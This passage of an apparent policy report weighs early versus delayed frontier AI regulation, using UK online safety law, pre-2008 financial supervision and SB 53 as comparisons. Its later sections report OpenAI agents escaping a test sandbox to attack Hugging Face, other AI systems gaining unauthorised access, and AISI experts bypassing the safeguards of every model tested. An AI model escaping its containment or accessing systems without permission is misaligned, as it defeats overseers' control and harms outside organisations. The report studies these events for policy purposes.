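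The direct costs have been close to the forecast. Ofcom had expected an age check to cost between 5p and 30p, and the median among the companies it examined was about 6p. Set-up costs were mostly in the tens of thousands of pounds, which is trivial for Meta but a lot for a volunteer who runs a hobby forum. Small firms told Ofcom that costs had led some services to leave the market or block British users. Among the 200 or so most popular pornography sites, about 90% of the busiest had age checks, but no more than a quarter of the least busy did.

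Losing visitors may matter more to sites than the cost of the checks. Traffic fell sharply at sites that introduced checks, while ten of the 17 sites without checks that Ofcom tracked gained visitors. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. A company that obeys the law can lose business to one that ignores it, the same problem that weakens voluntary commitments.

Some people evade the checks with a VPN, software that can make a user appear to be in another country. Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage* reports that daily VPN use in Britain rose from about 650,000 people before the July duties to 1.5 million in mid-August 2025, then settled at around 900,000. Many of these users were probably adults who did not want to prove their age. Only 5% of children told Ofcom they had got around an age check, though some may not have admitted it.

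Moving to another site is easier. Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 rather than relying on their memories. In a month, 8% visited a pornography site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Most visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that the checks often worked. But one 14-year-old boy had visited a single site in an earlier phase of the study. In this phase he visited 25 and spent nearly half his time on one without a check.

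Enforcement helps, but by July 2026 Ofcom had opened investigations covering only 88 of the roughly 20,000 pornography sites it estimates people in Britain visit. Most of the 88 had added age checks or blocked British users. In September it fined another provider £700,000 for lacking age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information, and the site has since introduced checks (Ofcom, 2026). A regulator of frontier AI would also face some evasion, because users could switch to models that foreign developers have published openly.

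### The lag between a decision and a duty

The main duties to protect children online came more than six years after ministers decided to legislate, and the duties for connected devices came more than four years after the equivalent decision.

| Stage | Online safety | Connected devices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to first bill | 25 months (April 2019 to May 2021) | 22 months (January 2020 to November 2021) |
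| First bill to Act | 29 months (to October 2023) | 12 months (to December 2022) |
| Act to duties | 21 months (to July 2025) | 17 months (to April 2024) |
| Total | 75 months | 51 months |

The online safety figure would be 86 months counting from Hancock's announcement in May 2018. The EU was faster with the Digital Services Act, whose first duties for large platforms began 32 months after the Commission proposed it.

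Some of this time was useful, because Parliament debated free speech and companies needed time to build age checks and change their products. The pandemic and two changes of prime minister in 2022 also caused delays. But even the device law, which had only three main requirements and little opposition, took more than four years.

Passing an Act does not guarantee that its duties will take effect. The Digital Economy Act 2017 also required commercial pornography sites to check users' ages, but ministers never brought that part into force. They abandoned it in October 2019 in favour of the wider online safety law, and children did not get the protection for almost six more years.

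When a law takes years to come into force, the technology it is meant to cover can change in the meantime. ChatGPT appeared between the white paper and the Online Safety Act, which missed some chatbots. If Britain decided in December 2026 to regulate frontier AI, the duties would begin in March 2031 if it moved as fast as it did on connected devices, or in March 2033 if it moved at the pace of online safety. A minister who waited for conclusive evidence of danger before starting would therefore face several more years of exposure after the evidence arrived.

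Lags can be much shorter. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it, partly because large developers already published safety frameworks. In June 2026 the British government announced that it would bar children under 16 from some social media services, and it expects the restrictions to apply from spring 2027. It can move that quickly because the Online Safety Act now lets ministers impose such restrictions by regulation, without a new Act. Ministers have no comparable power over frontier AI developers.

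## Financial regulation: voluntary supervision before and after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, American and British authorities left important parts of finance to voluntary supervision or to none. In the three cases described here, officials had evidence of danger years before the law changed. A regulator can fail to act because it lacks evidence, legal power, or the will to use the power it has. More evidence will not help much if the regulator lacks power or will.

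### The SEC's voluntary programme

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered to supervise large investment banks as whole groups. Until then it had regulated only their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, and no agency had power over the parent companies. Five banks that had no other group-wide supervisor joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

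The banks had good reasons to join. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), members could use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital their broker-dealers needed. The European Union was also going to restrict American banks that had no group-wide supervisor. In return, each bank agreed to report regularly, open its books to inspectors and hold enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured loans. It also agreed to report its capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets and to alert the SEC if the figure was likely to fall below 10%.

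About 13 SEC staff, in teams of three, monitored the banks through regular meetings and financial reports, and another seven carried out inspections. This was a small staff for five of the world's largest investment banks, but it had regular access to internal information, and many people now want outside testers of AI to have similar access.

### What supervisors saw at Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, joined in November 2005. Supervisors already knew that its holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and had exceeded the bank's own limits. They learned that its risk managers were short-staffed, lacked expertise in mortgages and sat at the same desk as the traders. In 2006, problems at a subsidiary showed them the kinds of risk that would cause the American mortgage crisis less than a year later. But the inspector general found that they did not make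 Bear Stearns reduce its holdings, and found no record that they had discussed with the bank a possible collapse of the whole mortgage market.

Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity standards throughout. In early March 2008 it had up to $21 billion in liquid assets, when the programme required $5 billion. In the week of 10 March, lenders refused to lend to it, even against high-quality collateral. By 16 March it had agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase, with financial support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

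The standards failed to reveal the danger partly because the 10% standard counted safer assets at less than their full value. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for every $1 of capital, so a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets could have wiped out that capital. But if the average weight was 30%, those assets would count as about $10, and $1 of capital would be enough to meet the standard. The programme set no limit on unweighted borrowing.

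The liquidity standard was based on the assumption that banks could always borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns was less confident of this, and from November 2006 it tried to get lenders to commit to such loans in advance. It also developed a test of whether it could survive a 60-day crisis. More than a year before it collapsed, the bank therefore had a more realistic view of the danger than its supervisors' standard reflected. An AI developer could similarly pass every official test while its own researchers doubted that the tests were adequate.

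### Whether the SEC lacked power or will

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme on 26 September 2008. By then it had no investment banks left to supervise. Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bank of America was buying Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. In an SEC statement, Cox said recent events had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He thought the programme was weaker because banks could leave whenever they liked. No agency had specific legal authority over them.

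The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, rejected the idea that regulators had lacked power. It concluded that the SEC could have required more capital and stopped risky practices at the investment banks, but did not.

The inspector general's evidence mostly supports the commission. The SEC approved four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them, and so gave up its best bargaining position. Its staff let the banks' internal auditors check risk controls, although the programme's rules required external auditors. A bank that left the programme would have lost its capital concession and faced difficulties in Europe. After Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC got the remaining banks to hold more liquid assets without any new law.

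Cox was partly right, because supervisors have less reason to press a bank that can leave voluntary supervision, and the SEC had no clear power to order a parent company to sell its mortgages. But a binding rule is not enough if nobody enforces it. The inspector general found that nearly a third of the firms covered by a separate, mandatory reporting rule had not filed the required documents, and that the SEC had not made them file.

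The inspector general did not claim that weak oversight had caused the collapse. SEC staff strongly disputed the findings, complaining that the expert behind much of the analysis had spent only three hours with them and pointing out that other kinds of institution had failed too. IndyMac, an ordinary bank under compulsory supervision, failed in July 2008, and Citigroup needed a government rescue although the Federal Reserve supervised it. The voluntary programme also took its capital standard from the compulsory regime for banks. The crisis is good evidence that the standards were too weak, but much weaker evidence that they failed because they were voluntary.

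### The 1998 request for evidence on derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. A company with a variable-rate loan can use one to swap its changing interest payments for fixed ones. Derivatives traded privately, rather than on a public exchange, are called over-the-counter derivatives. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, exempted many of these private deals from most of its rules. By mid-1997 the main types of over-the-counter derivatives had a face value of $28.7 trillion, about two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. Face value is much larger than the money at stake, and the CFTC estimated the contracts' market value at just over $860 billion.

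On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, then led by Brooksley Born, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (CFTC, 1998), a request for evidence on whether the existing exemptions still made sense and whether dealers should have to hold capital, keep records or report their trades. The CFTC left the exemptions in force and promised that any new restrictions would apply only to future deals. There was already some evidence of harm, as Congress's auditors had identified 360 substantial losses among derivatives users, 58% of which reportedly involved concerns about how dealers had sold the product.

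The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected the same day. Their best argument was about legal uncertainty. American law generally banned off-exchange futures contracts unless they were exempt, so doubts about the exemptions might encourage a party that had lost money to claim its contract was void. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, replied that the request had changed no contract's legal status, and that officials from the three agencies had been unable to cite any market disruption.

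The Treasury asked Congress to stop the CFTC from making new rules and to give the study to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of four agency heads. Born pointed out that the group had no budget or staff and had declined to do a narrower study four months earlier.

She also quoted Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying that nobody would fully know how vulnerable the market was "until we have it really tested", which he expected to happen eventually. Greenspan nevertheless saw little or no need for the futures law to cover financial derivatives. If only a crisis can reveal how dangerous a market is, a government that requires proof of the danger before it regulates can't act until a crisis has happened.

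In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge positions in derivatives, almost collapsed, and 14 financial institutions put in about $3.6 billion to save it. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate agriculture committee, and his House counterpart then asked the Working Group for a study. Lugar said at a later Senate hearing that they were worried both about the fund's near collapse and about the possibility that the CFTC would regulate derivatives on its own. That October, Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on most of these contracts for about six months.

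### How the decision to wait hid the evidence

In its November 1999 report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets unanimously recommended exempting most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the futures law. Born had left the CFTC by then. The group accepted that regulation might be needed later and promised to keep watching the market, which then had a face value of $80 trillion.

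Congress largely followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. The market had grown without comprehensive oversight by any agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, and the Act made such oversight much harder to introduce. It removed most private financial derivatives from the CFTC's authority. It also barred the SEC from trying to prevent fraud in swaps linked to securities by requiring reports or records on them.

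The government had decided to wait and see how the derivatives market developed, but had given up its best means of monitoring it. Surveys still measured the market's total size, but not how much each company owed to whom. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that officials had believed the market was spreading risk when it was concentrating it. A month before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the New York Fed was still asking about the exposures created by the bank's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. The insurer AIG had a $79 billion exposure to mortgage securities through derivatives whose terms its senior managers did not understand. The Federal Reserve had to lend it $85 billion that September.

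In 1998 the CFTC had some evidence and considerable legal power, and it wanted to investigate, but the rest of the government opposed it. After 2000 no agency had enough power, and as a result regulators lacked evidence. Congress could repeat this mistake with AI if it overrode state reporting requirements without replacing them.

Nobody can know whether Born's inquiry would have prevented the damage. At the end of 1998, 98% of the market consisted of interest-rate and currency contracts, which were not the main source of losses in 2008. The role of derivatives in the crisis is also disputed. Gary Gensler, the CFTC's chairman in 2010, called it central in testimony published by the CFTC. Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* says the commission's majority found that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly, but four of the ten commissioners dissented.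 The case for a reporting duty is stronger than the case for restrictions, because a register of trades would probably have shown AIG repeatedly taking on the same risk.

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 created such a duty. It requires many derivatives to trade on exchanges or similar platforms and to go through a clearing house, an intermediary that covers the losses if one side defaults. Even trades exempt from these requirements must be reported to regulators or data repositories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012). Congress therefore treated reporting a trade as a separate question from restricting it. But the SEC did not start requiring reports on its share of the market until November 2021.

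### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, was a set of daily interest rates that the British Bankers' Association, a trade body, produced from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. The association discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest. At least $300 trillion of contracts used these rates, so a change of one-hundredth of a percentage point could move about $30 billion a year between the parties.

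The banks had a conflict of interest, because their traders could profit from small changes in the rate and, during the crisis, a bank that admitted to high borrowing costs looked weak. In April 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported suspicions that banks were understating their costs, and a Barclays employee told the New York Fed that his bank was not submitting honest figures. In June the New York Fed sent the Bank of England proposals for reform. The trade body reviewed the system that year but left it largely unchanged.

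British regulators had some power to respond. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) found that neither submitting estimates nor running the benchmark was a regulated activity, so the Financial Services Authority could act only where the misconduct was connected to business it did regulate. Despite this gap, the authority investigated banks from 2009 and fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012.

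Ministers commissioned the review only after the findings against Barclays became public. Regulators needed several years to prove misconduct by particular banks, but the conflict of interest and the warnings of 2008 were enough to justify making banks keep records and accept supervision without that proof. The main thing missing between 2008 and 2012 was political will, though the authorities were also busy with the wider crisis.

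Ministers moved quickly once they decided to act. Martin Wheatley, a senior regulator, consulted for four weeks and published his plan on 28 September 2012. He recommended statutory regulation, a new administrator, external audits and a requirement for banks to support their estimates with transaction data. The minister Greg Clark said in the Wheatley Review's *Independent review into LIBOR published* that self-regulation had failed. The UK Government accepted every recommendation and amended a financial services bill already before Parliament. LIBOR came under statutory regulation in April 2013, less than ten months after the Barclays findings.

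The new law made LIBOR harder to manipulate, but it could not make banks lend to one another. Wheatley had concluded that LIBOR could be rehabilitated, but in 2017 regulators decided that too few real loans existed to support it in the long run. Most versions ended in December 2021.

### Laws written after a crisis

A crisis makes it easier to pass a law, but the law may not be a good one. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argues that legislators write financial laws when they know least about what went wrong, use whatever proposals are available and then find the results hard to repeal. The timing of Dodd-Frank supports her argument. Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to explain the 2008 crisis, but passed the Act six months before the commission reported.

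Some of Dodd-Frank had nothing to do with the crisis or with making banks safer. One section made companies disclose whether their products contained minerals that might finance armed groups in central Africa. The SEC estimated that companies would spend $3 billion to $4 billion to start complying.

Another part, the Volcker Rule, limits banks' trading for their own profit. The economists Jack Bao, Maureen O'Hara and Xing Zhou studied corporate bonds that had just lost their investment-grade rating, a change that leads many investors to sell. They found that these bonds became harder to trade after the rule took effect, because the banks it covered did less to match buyers with sellers and other dealers only partly replaced them. This is a harm, but it does not show that the rule did more harm than good.

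The evidence on derivatives is more favourable. Evangelos Benos, Richard Payne and Michalis Vasios found that trading costs fell for interest-rate swaps after Dodd-Frank moved them onto regulated platforms, where dealers had to compete more openly. The Act's derivatives reforms also addressed the problem more directly than the minerals rule did, because regulators had struggled in 2008 to find out who owed what.

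Critics can also point out that Congress later loosened its own rules. In 2018, with support from both parties, it raised the threshold at which banks automatically face stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank but had not made it fix its problems quickly enough. The review also identified the weaker rules that followed the 2018 law as a contributing cause. But the supervisors already had evidence and considerable power, so their failure resembles the SEC's at Bear Stearns.

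These examples suggest that a government which expects to regulate AI should work out the details before an emergency. They do not show that governments should wait for a crisis to end before they legislate. A law written in calmer conditions can also be poorly targeted, as the 2000 Act was even after six months of official study and a unanimous recommendation.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

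Financial danger often shows up in prices. By March 2008, investors wanted 4.6 percentage points more interest on one of Bear Stearns's ten-year bonds than on US government debt, up from 3.62 points shortly after the bank issued it. Regulators could see this without relying on the bank's statements. Frontier AI has no comparable market signal. A developer's share price mainly reflects its expected profits, and investors may ignore harm to outsiders if the company will never have to pay for it.

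Finance also has a long record of crises, including repeated bank panics in the nineteenth century and the Great Depression. Regulators can use this record to study how often banks fail and how losses spread. Yet according to Cox, banks' risk models before 2008 left out a mortgage collapse severe enough to bring down Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies. Frontier AI has existed for only a few years, and the number of known incidents is a poor guide to how often they happen. A legislator should therefore trust estimates of AI risk, high or low, less than estimates of financial risk.

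Delay may also have different consequences for AI than for finance. Governments responded to the 2008 crisis with emergency loans, guarantees and new capital for banks. Millions of people still lost their homes or jobs, but the financial system survived and Congress could change the law afterwards. Emergency lending would not resolve a biological attack or the loss of control of an AI system. The financial cases are therefore more useful for understanding why regulators fail to act on warnings than for estimating how much harm a similar delay over AI would cause.

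## Whether waiting to learn produces learning

Governments that have put off frontier AI laws have usually said they want to understand the technology first. In 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that voluntary measures would let it "test and learn what works". Waiting is worthwhile only if governments learn something that could change their decision, and learn it before serious harm occurs or the technology becomes too entrenched to change. Three years of voluntary commitments provide some evidence on whether these conditions hold.

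### Option value and Collingridge's dilemma

Option value is the benefit of delaying a costly decision until one knows more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in a 1974 article on environmental preservation. They considered a natural area that someone wants to develop. Society can preserve it this year and develop it next year, but not the reverse. People who expect to learn more about the area's worth should therefore be more willing to preserve it than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest, even if they do not mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry showed the same year that a planner who replaces every uncertain outcome with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

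Opponents of early AI regulation can use Arrow and Fisher's argument because statutes are hard to repeal. Supporters can use it too, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, or undo a deadly biological attack. The argument supports whichever choice is easier to reverse, which may well be a law with an expiry date.

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Scholars now call this problem Collingridge's dilemma, and it complicates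 both the case for waiting and the case for passing a detailed law early. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct.

### A worked example

A simple example shows how much a government must expect to learn before waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a 30% chance that frontier AI poses a severe risk, and otherwise it poses none. If the risk is severe, it will cause harm of 100 unless there is a law. A law costs 10, whether or not it is needed, and stops all harm from then on. The government can legislate now or wait, and a tenth of the harm would occur during the wait.

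Legislating now costs 10. Never legislating has an expected cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30.

The cost of waiting depends on *q*, the chance that the government learns the truth by the end of the wait. It has these parts:

- The expected harm during the wait is 0.3 × 10 = 3.
- If the government learns the truth, it legislates only if the risk is severe, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3.
- If it learns nothing, it still faces expected harm of 0.3 × 90 = 27, so it passes the law for 10.

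The total for waiting is 3 + 3*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 13 − 7*q*. Waiting beats legislating now if this total is less than 10, so *q* must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. If the government has only a 20% chance of learning the truth, the total is 11.6.

Suppose the government starts with a law that only requires companies to report what they know. This law costs 1 and raises the chance of learning the truth from 20% to 80%. The total becomes 1 + 13 − 5.6 = 8.4, which is lower than the total for either waiting without the reports or passing the full law at once. But the reports have to be informative. If they raised the chance only to 50%, the total would be 10.5, and the government would do better to pass the full law immediately.

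In the fraction 3/7, the 3 is the expected harm during the wait, and the 7 is what the government can expect to save by discovering that it does not need the law (0.7 × 10). Changing either number, or the cost of acting late, changes the answer.

| Change to the example | Chance of learning the truth above which waiting wins |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Only 5% of the harm falls during the wait | 21% |
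| A quarter of the harm falls during the wait | Waiting never wins |
| The law stops only half of the later harm | 21% |
| The law costs 15 if it comes late, because the technology is entrenched | 76% |
| The government may find out that an early law is unnecessary, and repeal then recovers half its cost | 86% |
| The chance that the risk is severe is 10% | Any chance above zero |

Waiting therefore makes sense for someone who thinks a severe risk is unlikely, but not for someone who expects much of the harm to come early. Drafters can remove most of the reason for delay by making the statute easy for Parliament to repeal.

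Real evidence rarely settles the matter as it does in the example, and usually shifts a government's estimate only a little. The example best fits hidden or slow harms, because if people noticed harm during the wait and traced it to AI, they would learn the truth from the harm itself. It also assumes that the government acts on what it learns. A government that discovers a severe risk and does nothing still suffers the remaining harm of 90, so it gains nothing from the discovery.

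### Slower adoption or learning through use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, presents a more elaborate model of the same choice for AI. In the model, a new technology speeds up economic growth but might cause a disaster, and industries that adopt it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, so it should adopt the technology gradually at first and faster as it becomes more confident. If the damage from a disaster would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Such a technology offers larger benefits, but it would also do more damage if it went wrong, so there is more to gain from learning about the danger first.

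Joshua Gans showed how much the case for waiting depends on where knowledge comes from. If regulators learn about harms mainly by watching people use AI, slower adoption also slows learning. Society may then do better to adopt AI faster, discover the problems and respond to them. His argument is stronger when people can stop using the technology if it turns out badly.

Which model fits depends on the harm. Gans's argument has some force for companion chatbots, because researchers probably cannot find out in a laboratory how they affect lonely teenagers over several years, though a small trial would put fewer teenagers at risk than a national launch. The argument has very little force for an AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the first use that provided any information could kill many people. Some learning about frontier AI also does not require public use.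 For example, OpenAI could learn from its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

Both models are mainly about how quickly businesses adopt a technology, while most proposed frontier laws are about what developers must test, report or withhold. A reporting duty could speed up learning without slowing adoption much, so it is compatible with both Acemoglu and Lensman's argument and Gans's.

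### The dispute over demanding more evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. They make no policy recommendations, so both sides of the debate can cite their work.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which their co-writer Stephen Casper wrote with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. It compares current demands for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which called for more research to delay regulation. It concludes that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and lists 15 goals for doing so.

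The historical comparison proves less than it seems to, because whether a bill would work is a good question even if some people have demanded evidence in bad faith. The stronger argument is about incentives. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, so a government that refuses to legislate without proof gives them a reason to withhold it. It is therefore fair to ask anyone who wants more evidence how they propose to get it. A politician who calls for more evidence but opposes requiring developers to disclose it has not explained how the government would get it.

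The case for waiting is also serious. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked in October 2023 how Britain could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has long argued that a society that bases policy on hypothetical worst cases will miss many of the best ones. The European Union's experience gives them some support. If the AI Act had passed quickly in its 2021 form, it would not have covered the technology that now causes most concern.

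The argument over California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to judge a decision to wait in hindsight. According to Mission Local, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom in 2024 that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". After the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Wiener said the critics had been wrong and his bill would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

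The attack refutes the critics' view that models escaping their developers' control was science fiction, but it does not prove that SB 1047 would have prevented the escape. The bill's audits would have begun only in 2026, and an auditor might or might not have noticed the flaw through which the agents escaped. The critics' doubts about the bill as a remedy remain unanswered because the bill never took effect.

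### What voluntary access taught AISI

Britain created AISI in November 2023 largely to fill gaps in ministers' knowledge, and it has learned a good deal since. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models it tested went from completing about a tenth of apprentice-level hacking tasks to about half. AISI's experts found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, but some safeguards were improving. Getting past those against biological misuse took the experts about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

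*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), a mostly favourable assessment, credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Developers would presumably have found some of these flaws themselves, but not necessarily before their customers did. Other countries' institutes also use AISI's testing software. None of this required a statute, so it counts in favour of the voluntary approach.

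AISI has mostly learned what existing models can do when someone misuses them, which is roughly what one would have expected. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that testers can work directly with today's models but have to infer what future ones will do. It also argues that misuse may be easier to evaluate than the risk of a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, which may prove intractable to evaluate.

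AISI's letter to Andy Burnham of 29 November 2026 follows the same pattern. In a passage that Byrne's transcript reproduces, AISI reported evidence that developers' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. It called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement (recursive self-improvement). The Straits Times attributed to the letter a claim that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript shows that these were Burnham's words. AISI was more cautious, though it did write that current safety techniques had "significant limitations".

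After three years of testing, AISI could tell ministers a lot about current models but much less about whether anyone would be able to control their successors. It may not learn that by running more of the same tests.

In the worked example, the whole benefit of waiting comes from the chance of discovering that the risk is mild and the law unnecessary. But DSIT wrote in 2024 that AISI would not aim to designate any system as "safe", because it was not clear that existing techniques could justify such a verdict. AISI's results could therefore alarm ministers, but were never likely to reassure them enough to drop the idea of a law. This weakens the case for having waited, though the results could still have helped ministers write a better law.

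AISI also depends on what others choose to show it. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access resumed after 17 days. Such an interruption does little harm if no important model is released during it, but it showed that AISI needs the goodwill of both the American government and the companies. A British statute could not entirely solve this problem. Parliament could bar a company from selling an untested model in Britain, but it could not make an American company hand over a model that the American government had told it to withhold.

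Several kinds of information are outside AISI's reach unless a company volunteers them:

- new models before their release;
- records of incidents inside the companies;
- internal data on how fast AI is accelerating research, including the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report;
- information on how a company's managers responded to warnings.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack illustrates the last of these. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. They also examined only events between 26 June and 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They learned a lot about how the agents behaved, but the agreement excluded the question a legislator would most like answered, which is whether OpenAI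 had acted responsibly. The independent checks that Burnham has proposed, perhaps by experts working inside the laboratories, would help fill this gap if they covered managers' decisions.

### The questions Britain set itself in 2024

The British government had also promised to study open questions while it waited. In February 2024, DSIT listed ten groups of them, which it planned to examine with experts "over the coming months" before publishing its discussion papers. The Conservatives lost office five months later, and neither they nor Labour have published a full set of answers.

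| Question from 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which risks should a law address? | Partly answered, by AISI's tests and the assessment by Bengio and colleagues |
| When should the government intervene, and for which systems? | Unanswered. A committee of MPs found in 2026 that Britain had set no thresholds for risk |
| Which obligations should developers have? | Answered only in outline, by Burnham's four principles |
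| What new powers do regulators need? | Disputed. A parliamentary committee wants a new regulator, and ministers stress the existing ones |
| Should certain capabilities lead to controls on publishing a model's weights? | No threshold exists |
| When might developers need to pause? | Unanswered, and leading developers have weakened their own pledges |

The government's record on pausing is particularly disappointing. DSIT expected voluntary measures to help build a wider consensus on whether any conditions would justify a pause. Instead, the companies that once published such conditions have moved away from them.

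The change of government explains some of the silence, and Labour had no duty to complete its predecessor's work. But it inherited the same civil servants and the same problem, and it had promised in its own manifesto to legislate.

Most of these questions also differ from the ones AISI was set up to answer. Testing models will not determine what powers a new regulator should have or who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Someone has to draft options, consult on them and choose. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews English law, did some of this work on liability in a July 2025 discussion paper. A government can do such work while the technology is still uncertain, and much of what ministers said they were waiting to learn depended on work of this kind that nobody had finished.

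### The first year of reports under SB 53

California chose a different way to learn with SB 53, which requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present the law as a way to ease the evidence dilemma, because it produces evidence for later policies and lets companies design their own precautions. They are not entirely detached, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group whose report shaped the law and has since joined Anthropic. But their description matches the reporting law in the worked example, so SB 53 is the best available test of whether such a law makes learning the truth more likely.

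After eleven months, the public has learned nothing directly from the incident reports, which the statute exempts from California's public records law (text reproduced by CounselStack). The state shares the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly in redacted form, according to CalMatters (2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

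Developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The default is every three months, but the statute lets a developer set another reasonable schedule, and the guidance in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* repeats this provision. These summaries are also confidential, so officials may know much more than the public does, and any judgement on the law at this stage is provisional.

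The law has already missed the most important incident of its first year. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The reporting duty covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

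There was some reason for that exclusion, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a state office that received a report each time would be overwhelmed. The drafters apparently did not allow for a test that reached another company's computers. According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover incidents disclosed later, in which Anthropic's and Meta's systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations, or a case in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

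If the first summary reports few incidents or none, that will mainly reflect the law's definition.

The law's other main duty requires companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives outsiders a standard to hold them to. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group claimed in February that OpenAI had broken the new law with its latest model release. OpenAI disputed the claim. Under a voluntary framework, the same complaint could have affected only the company's reputation.

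California has also learned about SB 53 from having it in place. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it. On 18 November the state government published recommendations from a review that Newsom had ordered. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

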